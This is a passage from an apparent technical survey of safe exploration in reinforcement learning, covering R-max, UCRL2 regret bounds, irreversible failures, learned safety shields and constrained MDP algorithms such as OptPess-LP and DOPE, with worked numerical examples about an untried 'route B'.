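If Rmax is 10 and the agent falls 0.5 short of the best achievable average, p must be at least 5%. An agent that keeps earning too little therefore keeps learning about unknown pairs, which can't go on forever because an MDP with N states and k actions allows at most N · k · m visits to them. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with high probability, R-max gets close to the best achievable reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

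The polynomial can still be enormous. Their proof sets m to at least (4 · N · T · Rmax / ε)³, where ε is the acceptable error. With five states, a T of 10, rewards of at most 1 and an ε of 0.1, that is 8 billion visits to each state-action pair. A designer who wants the agent to finish exploring has to choose a much smaller m and give up the proof's guarantee. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) write in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that R-max explores every pair exhaustively, which can be inefficient in large environments.

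### UCRL2: plan in the most favourable plausible model

R-max treats a state-action pair with m − 1 visits as if the agent knew nothing about it. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, which instead uses partial evidence through confidence intervals.

They measure performance by regret, the reward that the agent loses by having to learn. If ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve, the regret after T steps is

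regret(T) = T · ρ* − total reward collected in T steps

An agent stuck on a poor action loses the same amount at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step falls towards zero.

UCRL2 divides its run into episodes of varying length. At the start of each one, it computes the observed frequencies and builds the set of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given the data. For a pair with n visits, the plausible transition probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total, over all next states, of at most

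√( 14 · S · ln(2At/δ) / n )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the error probability. UCRL2 has a similar interval for each average reward. For an untried pair, the formula uses n = 1 and gives a value above 2, the largest difference possible. Every set of next-state probabilities is then plausible, including certain arrival in the best state.

From this set, UCRL2 picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward and a policy that is nearly optimal in it. It uses this policy until some state-action pair has been visited as many times in the current episode as in all earlier episodes, then starts again with the new data.

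With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

34 · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )

The diameter D of the MDP is the average time that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the ordered pair of states where this time is longest.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm and any large enough S, A, D and T, there is an MDP in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T). So no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with the square root of T in the worst case, although the upper and lower bounds differ in how they depend on D and S. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that R-max's guarantee corresponds to regret growing with T to the power 2/3 at best.

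As with R-max, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret after T steps can't exceed T. With 10 states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and a δ of 0.05, the bound on regret falls below T only after about 530 million steps.

### Why optimism corrects itself

The regret bound follows from choosing the most favourable MDP in the plausible set. If the true MDP is in that set, the chosen model predicts an average reward of at least ρ*, apart from a small computing error. The agent's regret is therefore no larger than the gap between the predicted reward and the reward it received. If there is a gap, the model must be wrong about state-action pairs that the agent is visiting, and those visits produce the data that correct it.

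The cost of these corrections adds up slowly. The possible error for a pair shrinks with 1/√n, so the total error over n visits is proportional to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

After 100 visits the sum is at most 20, and after 10,000 visits at most 200, so the average per visit falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The total is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over all S · A pairs, which gives 2√(SAT). The width of the intervals contributes another factor of √S, so the bound contains S√(AT).

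The diameter D matters because an error in a transition probability does more harm when the possible next states differ greatly in value. Jaksch and colleagues show that this difference is at most D, because the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in at most D steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step.

A pessimistic estimate lacks this feedback, which is why route B stayed blocked.

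### One confidence set, two ends

Robust shields and UCRL2 build the same kind of confidence set, but the shields' robust value iteration assigns as much probability as the set allows to the worst next state, while UCRL2 assigns as much as it allows to the best.

Suppose an action leads either to a prize worth 10 or to nothing, and the agent has seen each result half the time. If the plausible probabilities of the two results can differ from these frequencies by a total of 0.4, the chance of the prize could be anything from 30% to 70%. An optimist then values the action at 7 and a pessimist at 3. If another action always yields 5, only the optimist chooses the uncertain one. Before the first trial, the optimist's and pessimist's values for the uncertain action are 10 and 0. With enough data to reduce the allowed difference to 0.04, they are 5.2 and 4.8.

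Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) make this choice adjustable in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and values each action at a chosen quantile of that distribution. With plenty of data, a high quantile adds a bonus to uncertain actions and a low quantile subtracts a penalty. The average adjustment is about +1.64 · σ/√n at the 95% quantile, −1.64 · σ/√n at the 5% quantile and zero at the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value.

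They illustrate both ends with small examples. In one, a risky action leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one, and a safe action gives a modest reward. An agent that plans with the average outcome takes the risky action, while one that plans with a sufficiently low quantile avoids it. In the other, an exploratory action gives no reward but reveals which of two environments the agent is in. An agent with a fixed low quantile can avoid that action forever, because it learns nothing from the safe action and so never changes its decision.

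A shield could apply the optimistic rule to safety and allow an action until the evidence shows that it is too risky. The pessimistic rule can also apply to reward. MOReL, a method for learning from a fixed dataset, reverses R-max by assuming that state-action pairs the dataset covers poorly lead to a very bad state the agent can never leave.

### Counting the trips to route B

Route B shows what each attitude costs. Route A pays 1 and has such a long record that the agent practically knows its average reward. B is untried, and the agent has 1,000 episodes left. Consider three versions of B:

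- Good: B pays 10 and violates safety in 0.1% of episodes, as before.
- Worthless: B pays nothing, but the next episode starts normally.
- Fatal: B destroys the agent on the first trip, and all later rewards are zero.

Three agents face each version. The first follows a robust shield, which blocks B because A already meets the threshold. The second uses R-max with an m of 100 and an Rmax of 10. The third, a simplified UCRL agent, uses the earlier Hoeffding intervals, scaled to rewards between 0 and 10, with an error probability of 0.001, and recomputes them after every episode.

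| Version of B | Robust shield | R-max | Simplified UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 trips, reward about 1,000 | 1,000 trips, reward about 10,000 | 1,000 trips, reward about 10,000 |
| Worthless | 0 trips, reward about 1,000 | 100 trips, reward about 900 | 381 trips, reward about 619 |
| Fatal | 0 trips, reward about 1,000 | 1 trip, reward 0 | 1 trip, reward 0 |

If B is good, both optimists choose it at once and never have a reason to leave.

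If B is worthless, R-max returns to A as soon as B becomes known. The UCRL agent returns when the upper end of B's interval falls below 1, which takes 381 trips. UCRL2's own intervals are wider and would keep the agent on B for all 1,000 episodes. The losses end once the agent returns to A, so over a million episodes they would hardly matter.

If B is fatal, the first trip shows that the optimistic assumption was wrong, but the agent can no longer use that knowledge. R-max can complete its planned 100 visits to B only if the agent survives the first 99. A smaller danger only delays the outcome. If B destroyed the agent on 40% of trips, an optimistic agent would last 2.5 trips on average, including the fatal one.

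### The proofs assume that mistakes are recoverable

In the fatal version, no policy leads from the destroyed state back to the start. The diameter D is therefore infinite, and UCRL2's regret bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues explain that exploring may take an agent into a bad part of the environment, and that it can then need up to D steps to return. They say that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting regret bound.

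In the five-cell corridor, the diameter is infinite if the agent can step back between cells but can't leave the pit. If a technician retrieves the agent from the pit and puts it back in cell 1, which takes 100 steps, the diameter is about 2,000. Most of that comes from reaching the pit, since an agent trying to fall in would need about 1,000 attempts. The diameter can therefore make an environment look harder than it is, but a finite diameter guarantees a way back.

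Resets have the same effect. Optimistic exploration remains practical in a simulator if a violation only ends the episode and the next one starts normally. On a physical robot, a violation may make further episodes impossible.

R-max deals with irreversible states through its definition of success. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as the long-run average reward it guarantees from the worst starting state. In the fatal version of route B, the destroyed state has a value of zero, so even the best policy has a value of zero, which a destroyed agent attains. They defend this definition by arguing that nobody can expect an agent without prior knowledge to guess the right action before trying the others. They also say their results are mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other.

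Some later work relaxes the finite-diameter condition. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) presents a version of UCRL for environments where the model lists states that the agent can't reach. An agent using ordinary UCRL would keep trying to reach them. If the algorithm only considers states already seen, the agent may miss reachable states and lose reward at every step. The new version therefore reconsiders transitions to unseen states from time to time. This helps with unreachable states, but it doesn't address fatal actions, which lead to states the agent can't leave.

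*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) observes that safe reinforcement learning often has to deal with states that the agent never leaves, such as unrecoverable safety failures.

### Agents that must try everything

Low regret is a demanding goal because it compares the agent with a policy that made no mistakes from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker goal, is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. Earlier mistakes don't count, so an agent in an inescapable trap can satisfy the definition.

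The definition is also demanding because the agent must achieve this in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including ones that change over time or don't offer resets.

The theorem adds the assumption, called No Heaven, that no sequence of actions in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the latter "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability to reach that state, though they accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program.

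The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every plan infinitely often, including dangerous ones. Suppose the agent tries a plan 50 times and then gives it up for good, although the opportunity keeps coming back. A second environment could match the real one so far but give the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent's data fit both environments equally well. In the second one, the agent never makes the 51st attempt, so its reward stays far below the best achievable and it is not asymptotically optimal. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%.

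This version of the theorem is for strong asymptotic optimality, in which the gap to the best achievable reward disappears. A slightly weaker result holds when only the average gap over time disappears. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is optimal in the strong sense and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues say that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything in this way, even without the No Heaven assumption.

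The result relies on the agent being unable to rule out any computable environment, however contrived, so it doesn't apply to every learning agent. An agent that knows it is in a finite MDP with fixed probabilities can stop exploring after enough trials, as R-max does. Cohen and colleagues reply that the real world is not a finite MDP whose state the agent can fully observe, so they expect the problem to persist as agents become more capable. The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction will occur.

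Giving up the guarantee allows an agent to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always take a reward of 0.5 or try an action whose reward is 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the date never coming. One early attempt raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so it should explore. After a failed attempt at step 100, it is about 99% sure that the date will never come. Trying again would then have an expected value below 0.46, so it should stop. The date may still come, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

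They conclude that the usual assumption that mistakes are recoverable may have led the field "entirely astray" in preparing agents for dangerous environments, and that research on safe exploration needs different goals. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it defers to the mentor less and less often.

### What remains possible when mistakes are permanent

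*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) makes the limits more precise with a minimal example. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a state that always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever policy it follows, its average loss is at least 0.5 per step in one of the two possible environments. Neither optimism nor pessimism helps, because the agent sees the starting state only once. Wang and Si show that the agent can again achieve low regret if it can keep moving among all the states that matter in the long run.

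Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the same dilemma "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They group the ways around it into three kinds: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and giving it outside help. They use the third, and assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Under standard learning assumptions, their agent's average loss relative to a mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help, even though some errors are permanent.

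Without a mentor, an agent may still be able to decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025) study this case in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either does nothing, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy, which works in familiar situations but can cause unlimited harm in unfamiliar ones. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

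They also prove that caution can lead to large regret. Suppose that all T situations are very unfamiliar, and that acting either always gives a reward of 1 or always causes a loss proportional to T. Acting even once risks the large loss, and never acting may forgo a reward of 1 in every round, so the agent's expected regret grows in proportion to T either way. Their algorithm therefore acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and only if the data have not already shown that acting is harmful. Its average loss goes to zero when the situations come from a fixed distribution.

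Song and colleagues instead make the agent more optimistic over time. It starts with low quantiles and gradually moves to higher ones, soonest for the pairs it has visited least, and they prove that its expected regret grows roughly with the square root of T. But they compare the agent with the best policy from the states it reaches, so it has no further regret once it is in a trap. They also distinguish their work from safe exploration, since they study the risk of acting on poor estimates, which falls as data accumulate. A cautious start would only postpone the danger of route B, because trips along A provide no evidence about B. The first trip along B is as risky after 1,000 episodes as at the beginning.

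## What happens if untried actions are allowed until they fail?

A shield that allows every action until there is evidence against it avoids the exploration deadlock, because the agent may take untried actions. But the agent then discovers unsafe actions by taking them. The number of safety violations depends on how strongly one violation counts as evidence against the action that caused it, and on whether it also counts against similar actions.

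### One violation per unsafe pair

In the simplest case, an unsafe state-action pair always causes a violation at once, and the shield blocks the pair immediately afterwards. Each unsafe pair can then cause only one violation, so

total violations ≤ number of unsafe pairs the agent reaches

An environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 state-action pairs, so the agent causes at most 400 violations, however long it runs. The shield never blocks a safe pair, because safe pairs never cause violations.

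The bound fails if the shield updates late. A shield that updates only every 1,000 episodes lets the agent make the same mistake in all 1,000.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extend the idea to violations that are random or come several steps later. Their method, barrier learning, keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair. Every entry starts at 0, which means "presumed safe", and the agent chooses only among pairs with a 0. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the learner changes the entry for (s, a) to −∞ for good in either of two cases:

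- The step caused damage.
- Every action in s′ already has an entry of −∞.

After one failure, the second rule can remove the earlier steps that lead towards it without further damage. In the one-way corridor, the agent falls into the pit about once in 1,000 crossings. After the first fall, the learner removes the step from cell 4. The next time the agent enters cell 4, it has no allowed action there, so the learner removes the step from cell 3 as well. Over two more visits, the learner removes the steps from cells 2 and 1, and the agent waits in cell 1 from then on. *Assured RL* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the method, points out that an agent can recognise unsafe states this way many steps before any damage would occur.

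Castellano and colleagues prove a bound on exposure, which is the number of times the agent takes an unsafe pair, whether or not damage follows. With S states and A actions, the expected exposure is at most

(L + 1) · S · A · ln(S · A + 1) / ρ

Here ρ is a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities, like p_min earlier, and L is the lag, the largest number of steps that may pass before an unsafe pair is detected. With 100 states, four actions, a ρ of 0.1 and a lag of 5, the bound is about 144,000. It also applies to the expected time until the learner has found every unsafe pair. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. There are far fewer actual violations, at most 400 in this example, because each one removes the pair that caused it.

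The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities and a learner that can try any action in any state at will, without first having to reach that state. It also assumes that learning continues after damage.

In their experiment, a simulated robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided the robot's positions, headings and actions into 28,224 state-action pairs and learned the barrier over two million episodes. A new agent then used this barrier while learning to reach a goal. It reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent did so in 49 after 20,000 episodes and did no better after 50,000. This comparison doesn't count the crashes during the two million episodes used to learn the barrier.

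The main limitation is that the bound applies to a threshold of zero. On the two routes from earlier, a barrier learner would remove route A after about 100 trips and route B, if the agent kept taking it, after about 1,000, leaving the agent with no route. The true-model shield with a threshold of zero would also block both routes, so this isn't a learning error.

### When one violation proves little

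With a 5% threshold, a single violation doesn't show that an action is unsafe, because acceptable actions also fail sometimes. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a sequential test, which they analyse for single choices without later consequences.

The designer chooses a threshold μ, a margin ε and an error probability α. The test keeps a running score for each action, starting at zero. A violation adds ln(μ / (μ − ε)), and a trial without one subtracts ln((1 − μ + ε) / (1 − μ)). When the score reaches ln(1/α), the learner permanently removes the action. It eventually removes every action whose violation rate is above μ, and the probability that it removes any given action whose rate is at most μ − ε is at most α.

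Take a μ of 5% and an α of 1%. If the margin is four percentage points, a violation adds 1.61 to the score, a trial without one subtracts 0.041, and the learner removes the action at 4.61. No action can reach that score with fewer than three violations. From the inequalities in their proof, we can work out upper limits on the average cost of removing one unsafe action:

| True violation rate | Margin of 4 points | Margin of 1 point |
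|---|---|---|
| Just above 5% | 113 trials, 6 violations | 3,809 trials, 190 violations |
| 40% | 8 trials, 3 violations | 57 trials, 23 violations |

The total can therefore be hundreds of times the number of unsafe actions. The most dangerous actions take the fewest trials to identify. Borderline ones take far more, although each trial does less harm.

A wide margin reduces violations but removes more safe actions. With the four-point margin, the score drifts upwards for any action with a violation rate above about 2.5%. An action with a rate of 3% is acceptable under the 5% threshold, yet the learner will eventually remove it and never try it again. Starting from optimism therefore avoids the original deadlock but can still permanently block safe actions. Optimistic interval shields, which block an action only when the lower end of its risk interval exceeds the threshold, have no such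 margin, but an unlucky run of violations can also make them block a safe action.

### Making one violation count for many histories

A limit of one violation per pair still allows millions of violations if there are millions of pairs. An agent that sees camera images may never see exactly the same image twice. Two shields from 2022 therefore learn a smaller model by merging similar histories, so a violation in one situation also counts in similar ones.

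Waga and colleagues call their method dynamic shielding. It works in four steps:

1. The program records what the agent did, how the environment responded and what the result was.
2. It arranges these histories as a tree, in which histories with the same beginning share a branch.
3. It merges two points in the tree if what followed them is compatible, and treats them as one state.
4. It solves the safety game on the merged model to get a shield, and repeats the process as new data arrive.

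Suppose a car drove forward after one history and hit a wall, and a second history has so far continued in the same way as the first. If the program merges the two histories, the shield blocks driving forward after both, although the agent has tried it after only one.

The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. Early in learning, the data contradict few merges, so RPNI merges too much and marks safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a continuation longer than a minimum length. They set this minimum higher when episodes are short.

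For an action with no data, they add an artificial state that counts as permanently safe and assume that the action leads there. Without this state, the shield would block the action because the game would contain no safe move after it. But if any recorded response of the environment to an action leads to a violation, the shield blocks the action, even when the environment's other responses are unknown. One violation is enough because they assume that the agent's action and the environment's response together determine the result.

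They tested the method on seven benchmarks, with 30 training runs for each. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven, but the size of the gain varied. It reduced such episodes by about 77% against unshielded learning in a car-racing game, but only from 6,996 to 5,623, or about 20%, in a small grid where a robot has to avoid a second robot. The resulting controllers varied too:

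| Benchmark | Mean reward, no shield | Mean reward, dynamic shield | Safe test episodes, no shield | Safe test episodes, dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% |
| Car racing | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% |
| Grid with two robots | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |

Waga and colleagues think the two poor results probably come from merging, which can block useful actions along with harmful ones. If so, a form of the deadlock has returned. An action that hasn't been tried after one history can be blocked because it has a bad record after a similar one, and the block then prevents the trial that would show whether the two histories differ. Their guarantee that the shield becomes safe in the limit doesn't rule this out. It requires that the agent eventually explore everything the shield allows and that episodes be long enough,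 but they note that the shield itself interferes with data collection.

Safe padding, an earlier and more cautious method, did badly in the same experiments. It counts a state as safe only if every action in it is safe. This often left no safe action to offer, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield. In the grid with two robots, safe padding had 7,322 undesired episodes, more than unshielded learning.

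Tappler and colleagues also merge histories, but they allow for chance. Their algorithm, IOALERGIA, merges two points if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them, and it estimates transition probabilities from the merged counts. It works on a simplified description of each situation, which in their grid worlds contains only the type of terrain and which neighbouring tiles are pits.

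In the training model, an untried action leaves the agent where it is, so its estimated probability of staying safe is 100%. The shield blocks any action whose probability of staying safe is below 95% of the best available. Suppose three actions in a state each carry a 10% risk and the agent has never tried the fourth. The shield then blocks the first three, because their 90% chance of staying safe is below 95% of the fourth's 100%. The agent has to take the untried action. Even if that action leads straight into a pit, the agent may have to take it many times, because the shield changes only every 1,000 episodes.

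Tappler and colleagues tested 24 grids with slippery tiles, in three layouts and eight sizes, and repeated each experiment 30 times with 30,000 training episodes. In the larger grids of two layouts, shielded agents learned faster and fell into fewer pits. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had no consistently good policy after 30,000. The shield made almost no difference in the smallest grids of these two layouts or in any grid of the third layout, where agents found safe paths without it.

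Many violations remained. The first shield permits every action, and in the zigzag layout the agents' average return started at about −100, the penalty for falling into a pit. In the largest zigzag grid, the number of violations at the end of training still varied widely between repetitions, perhaps because some learned models missed safety-relevant details. Tappler and colleagues conclude that their method can't enforce absolute safety.

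### When a neural network sets the default

In a table, the designer can initially set every entry to "presumed safe". But a neural network produces an output for every situation even before training, and that output may happen to be "unsafe".

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, build a shield from a network that predicts the states that would follow each action and labels them safe or unsafe. They warn that if the network starts by labelling everything unsafe, the shield can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the labels. They therefore train the agent without the shield's protection at first, and switch the shield on when the network's errors in predicting violations stop falling.

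The same failure can occur while the network is learning. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train a network to satisfy a consistency rule for environments without randomness. Under this rule, a state-action pair is unsafe if its state is already a failure, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. Labelling every pair unsafe satisfies the rule, so checking the labels against each other can't reveal the mistake. Under every other consistent labelling, the agent can stay safe for ever in the region labelled safe. They found that training on examples already known to be safe helps prevent the network from labelling every pair unsafe.

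### When is the price acceptable?

Allowing untried actions makes sense if violations have minor consequences, as they usually do in a simulator. If a reset takes a minute, recovering from the 400 violations in the first example takes less than seven hours. But if each violation wrecks a drone worth $2,000, they cost up to $800,000.

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that B is the good route, and otherwise it violates safety on 40% of trips. Over 1,000 episodes, trying B under the sequential test with the four-point margin earns about 900 more reward on average than staying on A, with about two extra violations. That tradeoff is well worth making in a simulator and may be reasonable for a robot that only gets scratched.

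For systems that can take a limited amount of damage, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give the agent a damage budget for each run. They compute the smallest budget with which each action is certain to be safe, and the agent may take the action only if it has at least that much left. This keeps damage within the budget once the agent knows these minimums, but the agent can exceed the budget while it is still learning them from its own trials.

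If a violation destroys the agent or kills someone, even a bound of one violation is too high. A better rule for learning from violations can reduce their number, but it can't prevent the first one. The sequential test above can't remove a dangerous route before its third violation, and an agent destroyed by the first won't reach the third. A replacement agent could use the record, but only after the first loss. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), who propose a newer shield for unknown environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, say that training without prior knowledge unavoidably carries significant safety risks.

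## Can an agent be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety?

An agent can be both if the safety rule limits average risk and the agent starts with a policy that stays below the limit. The remaining margin allows rare trials of actions that the agent still assumes are dangerous. The agent can then learn whether those actions are safe without exceeding the limit, although an individual trial may cause harm.

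### A budget for expected cost

The usual model here is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP in which each state-action pair has a safety cost as well as a reward. Episodes last H steps, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ C

where C is the budget. If the cost is 1 when the agent first enters a bad state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability of a violation, and the budget is the safety threshold.

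The best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives an example in which the agent reaches a certain state with probability p. One action there gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and the other gives neither. If the budget for expected cost is C, the agent should take the costly action with probability C/p, which uses the whole budget without exceeding it. When p is 90% and C is 0.1, the agent should take that action on one in nine visits to the state.

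In this literature, "no constraint violation" means that the expected cost of the agent's policy is within the budget in every episode. With a budget of 5%, an agent can satisfy the constraint and still have an accident in one episode out of 20.

### Spending the spare risk on route B

Route A fails in 1% of episodes and the threshold is 5%, so an agent that always takes A leaves four percentage points unused. This unused part of the budget is the slack. Suppose the agent takes the untried route B with probability q and counts every trip along it as a certain failure. The constraint is then

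0.01 · (1 − q) + 1 · q ≤ 0.05

so q can be at most 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. At that fixed rate, the 149 clean trials that would release B take about 3,690 episodes on average. The agent loses nothing by waiting, since with B paying 10 it earns about 1.36 per episode instead of 1.

The worst-case risk of this mixture is exactly 5%. Its real risk is about 0.96% if B is the good route and about 2.6% if B fails on 40% of trips.

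Whether a shield permits these trials depends on what it judges. A shield that judges actions singly compares B's own robust risk, almost 100%, with the threshold, so it blocks B however safe the agent's other choices are. Now suppose the shield judges probability distributions over actions. If ρ(a) is the probability of choosing action a, the shield allows the distribution ρ if

Σ ρ(a) · risk(s, a) ≤ threshold

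This is the inequality above, and it allows B up to 4% of the time. Both shields use the same data, worst-case estimates and threshold. The second also allows every mixture of the actions that the first allows, because an average of risks below 5% is also below 5%. The second shield avoids the deadlock because it limits how often the agent can take the untried action instead of blocking it by default.

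Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built a shield of the second kind, which also tracks the remaining budget from step to step. But they took their data from a simulator that can sample any state-action pair, so they didn't need the shield to permit exploration.

Such a shield needs access to the agent's probabilities, because a single choice of B doesn't show whether it is a rare permitted trial or something the agent does often. One solution is for the shield to make the random choice itself at the start of each episode and store the result. In the one-way corridor, waiting in cell 1 has no risk, so the agent may walk the whole corridor in 5% of episodes. If the shield applied the 5% threshold again at cell 1 after the draw, it would block the walk it had just permitted.

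The agent can try B more often as evidence of B's safety accumulates. After 50 trips without a violation, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on B's risk is about 14%, and the permitted share of B rises to about 31%. If the shield recalculates the share after every trip, 149 trials without a violation take only about 625 episodes. Intervals that stay valid under repeated recalculation are wider, so the actual number of episodes would be somewhat higher.

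The amount of slack has a large effect:

| Route A's violation rate | Slack (percentage points) | Highest permitted share of B | Episodes for 149 trials at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5% | 2,980 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.04% | about 3,690 |
| 4% | 1 | 1.04% | about 14,300 |
| 4.9% | 0.1 | 0.11% | about 142,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | never |

### OptPess-LP and DOPE

Several algorithms extend this idea to environments with many states and steps. They are optimistic about reward, so that the agent favors new actions, and pessimistic about cost, so that it tries them only as often as the budget allows.

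OptPess-LP, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, was the first such algorithm for unknown transition probabilities to come with a guarantee of low regret. The designer supplies a safe baseline, which is a policy known to cost less than the budget, and its expected cost. In each episode the agent does the following:

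1. It estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its counts, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
2. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to each reward and a smaller multiple to each cost.
3. It computes the baseline's cost from these raised estimates. If the result is not below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget, the agent follows the baseline.
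4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose raised cost is within the budget and follows the one with the highest raised reward.

The agent needs step 3 even though it already knows that the baseline is safe, because the raised estimates don't reflect this knowledge at first. The baseline may appear to exceed the budget, and then there may be no policy that passes the test in step 4. Once the agent has followed the baseline often enough, the baseline passes by a margin, and policies close to it pass too, including mixtures that contain a little of an untried action.

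Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy stays within the budget in every episode. Over K episodes, its regret compared with the best policy within the budget grows in proportion to

H³ · √(S³ · A · K) / slack

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K. Here S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This bound rules out a permanent deadlock over a worthwhile action, since the regret of an agent stuck on route A would grow in proportion to K.

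The wait can still be very long. Under the paper's formulas, with a million episodes planned and a δ of 0.001, the agent follows route A for about 242,000 episodes. After that it may take B in only about 0.2% of episodes, partly because the algorithm doesn't cap the raised cost of an untried action at 1, the most a real trip can cost. B's raised cost is almost 10.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found the same problem when they implemented OptPess-LP, which kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. Like UCRL2, it plans with the most rewarding transition probabilities that fit the data. These probabilities might make a dangerous policy appear safe, so DOPE raises the safety costs enough to cover any resulting error.

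DOPE reduces the bound to

H³ · S · √(A · K) / slack

which is ten times lower than OptPess-LP's in an environment with 100 states. It also starts with a phase in which the agent only follows the baseline. The length of that phase grows with 1/slack².

Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on two small problems. In one, a wireless station streams media to a device and may use its fast service in at most five of the ten steps on average. The baseline used a fifth of that budget. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP exceeded the budget, but DOPE's regret began to level off while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a steady rate. The regret of OptCMDP, which is optimistic about cost as well as reward, levelled off soonest, but OptCMDP exceeded the budget by a wide margin during learning.

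### Why the slack matters so much

The slack appears in these bounds because it limits how far the agent can move away from the baseline. Let u be the amount by which uncertainty raises the cost of the best policy, and suppose the baseline's own cost is well known. If the best policy really uses the whole budget, the agent can mix it in with a share of at most

slack / (slack + u)

The rest of the time, the agent follows the baseline. This share is u/(slack + u), which is at most u/slack, so the reward lost to caution is at most proportional to u/slack. The total uncertainty over K episodes grows with √K, as it does for UCRL2, so the total reward lost to caution is at most proportional to √K/slack.

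The early phase follows from a similar calculation. The uncertainty about the baseline must fall below a fraction of the slack. This uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n after n visits, so n must grow as 1/slack².

A baseline with more slack is not always better in practice. In experiments by Bura and colleagues, less cautious baselines led to somewhat lower regret, probably because they earned more reward while the agent was learning.

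Later work first improved the other parts of the bound. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the factor H³ to H^2.5 by estimating costs more tightly. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to very large state spaces, provided that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on a known set of features. It also changed when the agent uses the baseline. In the simpler version of the algorithm, for single decisions, the agent follows the baseline only while it is too uncertain about the baseline's cost, and the number of such rounds grows only with the logarithm of K.

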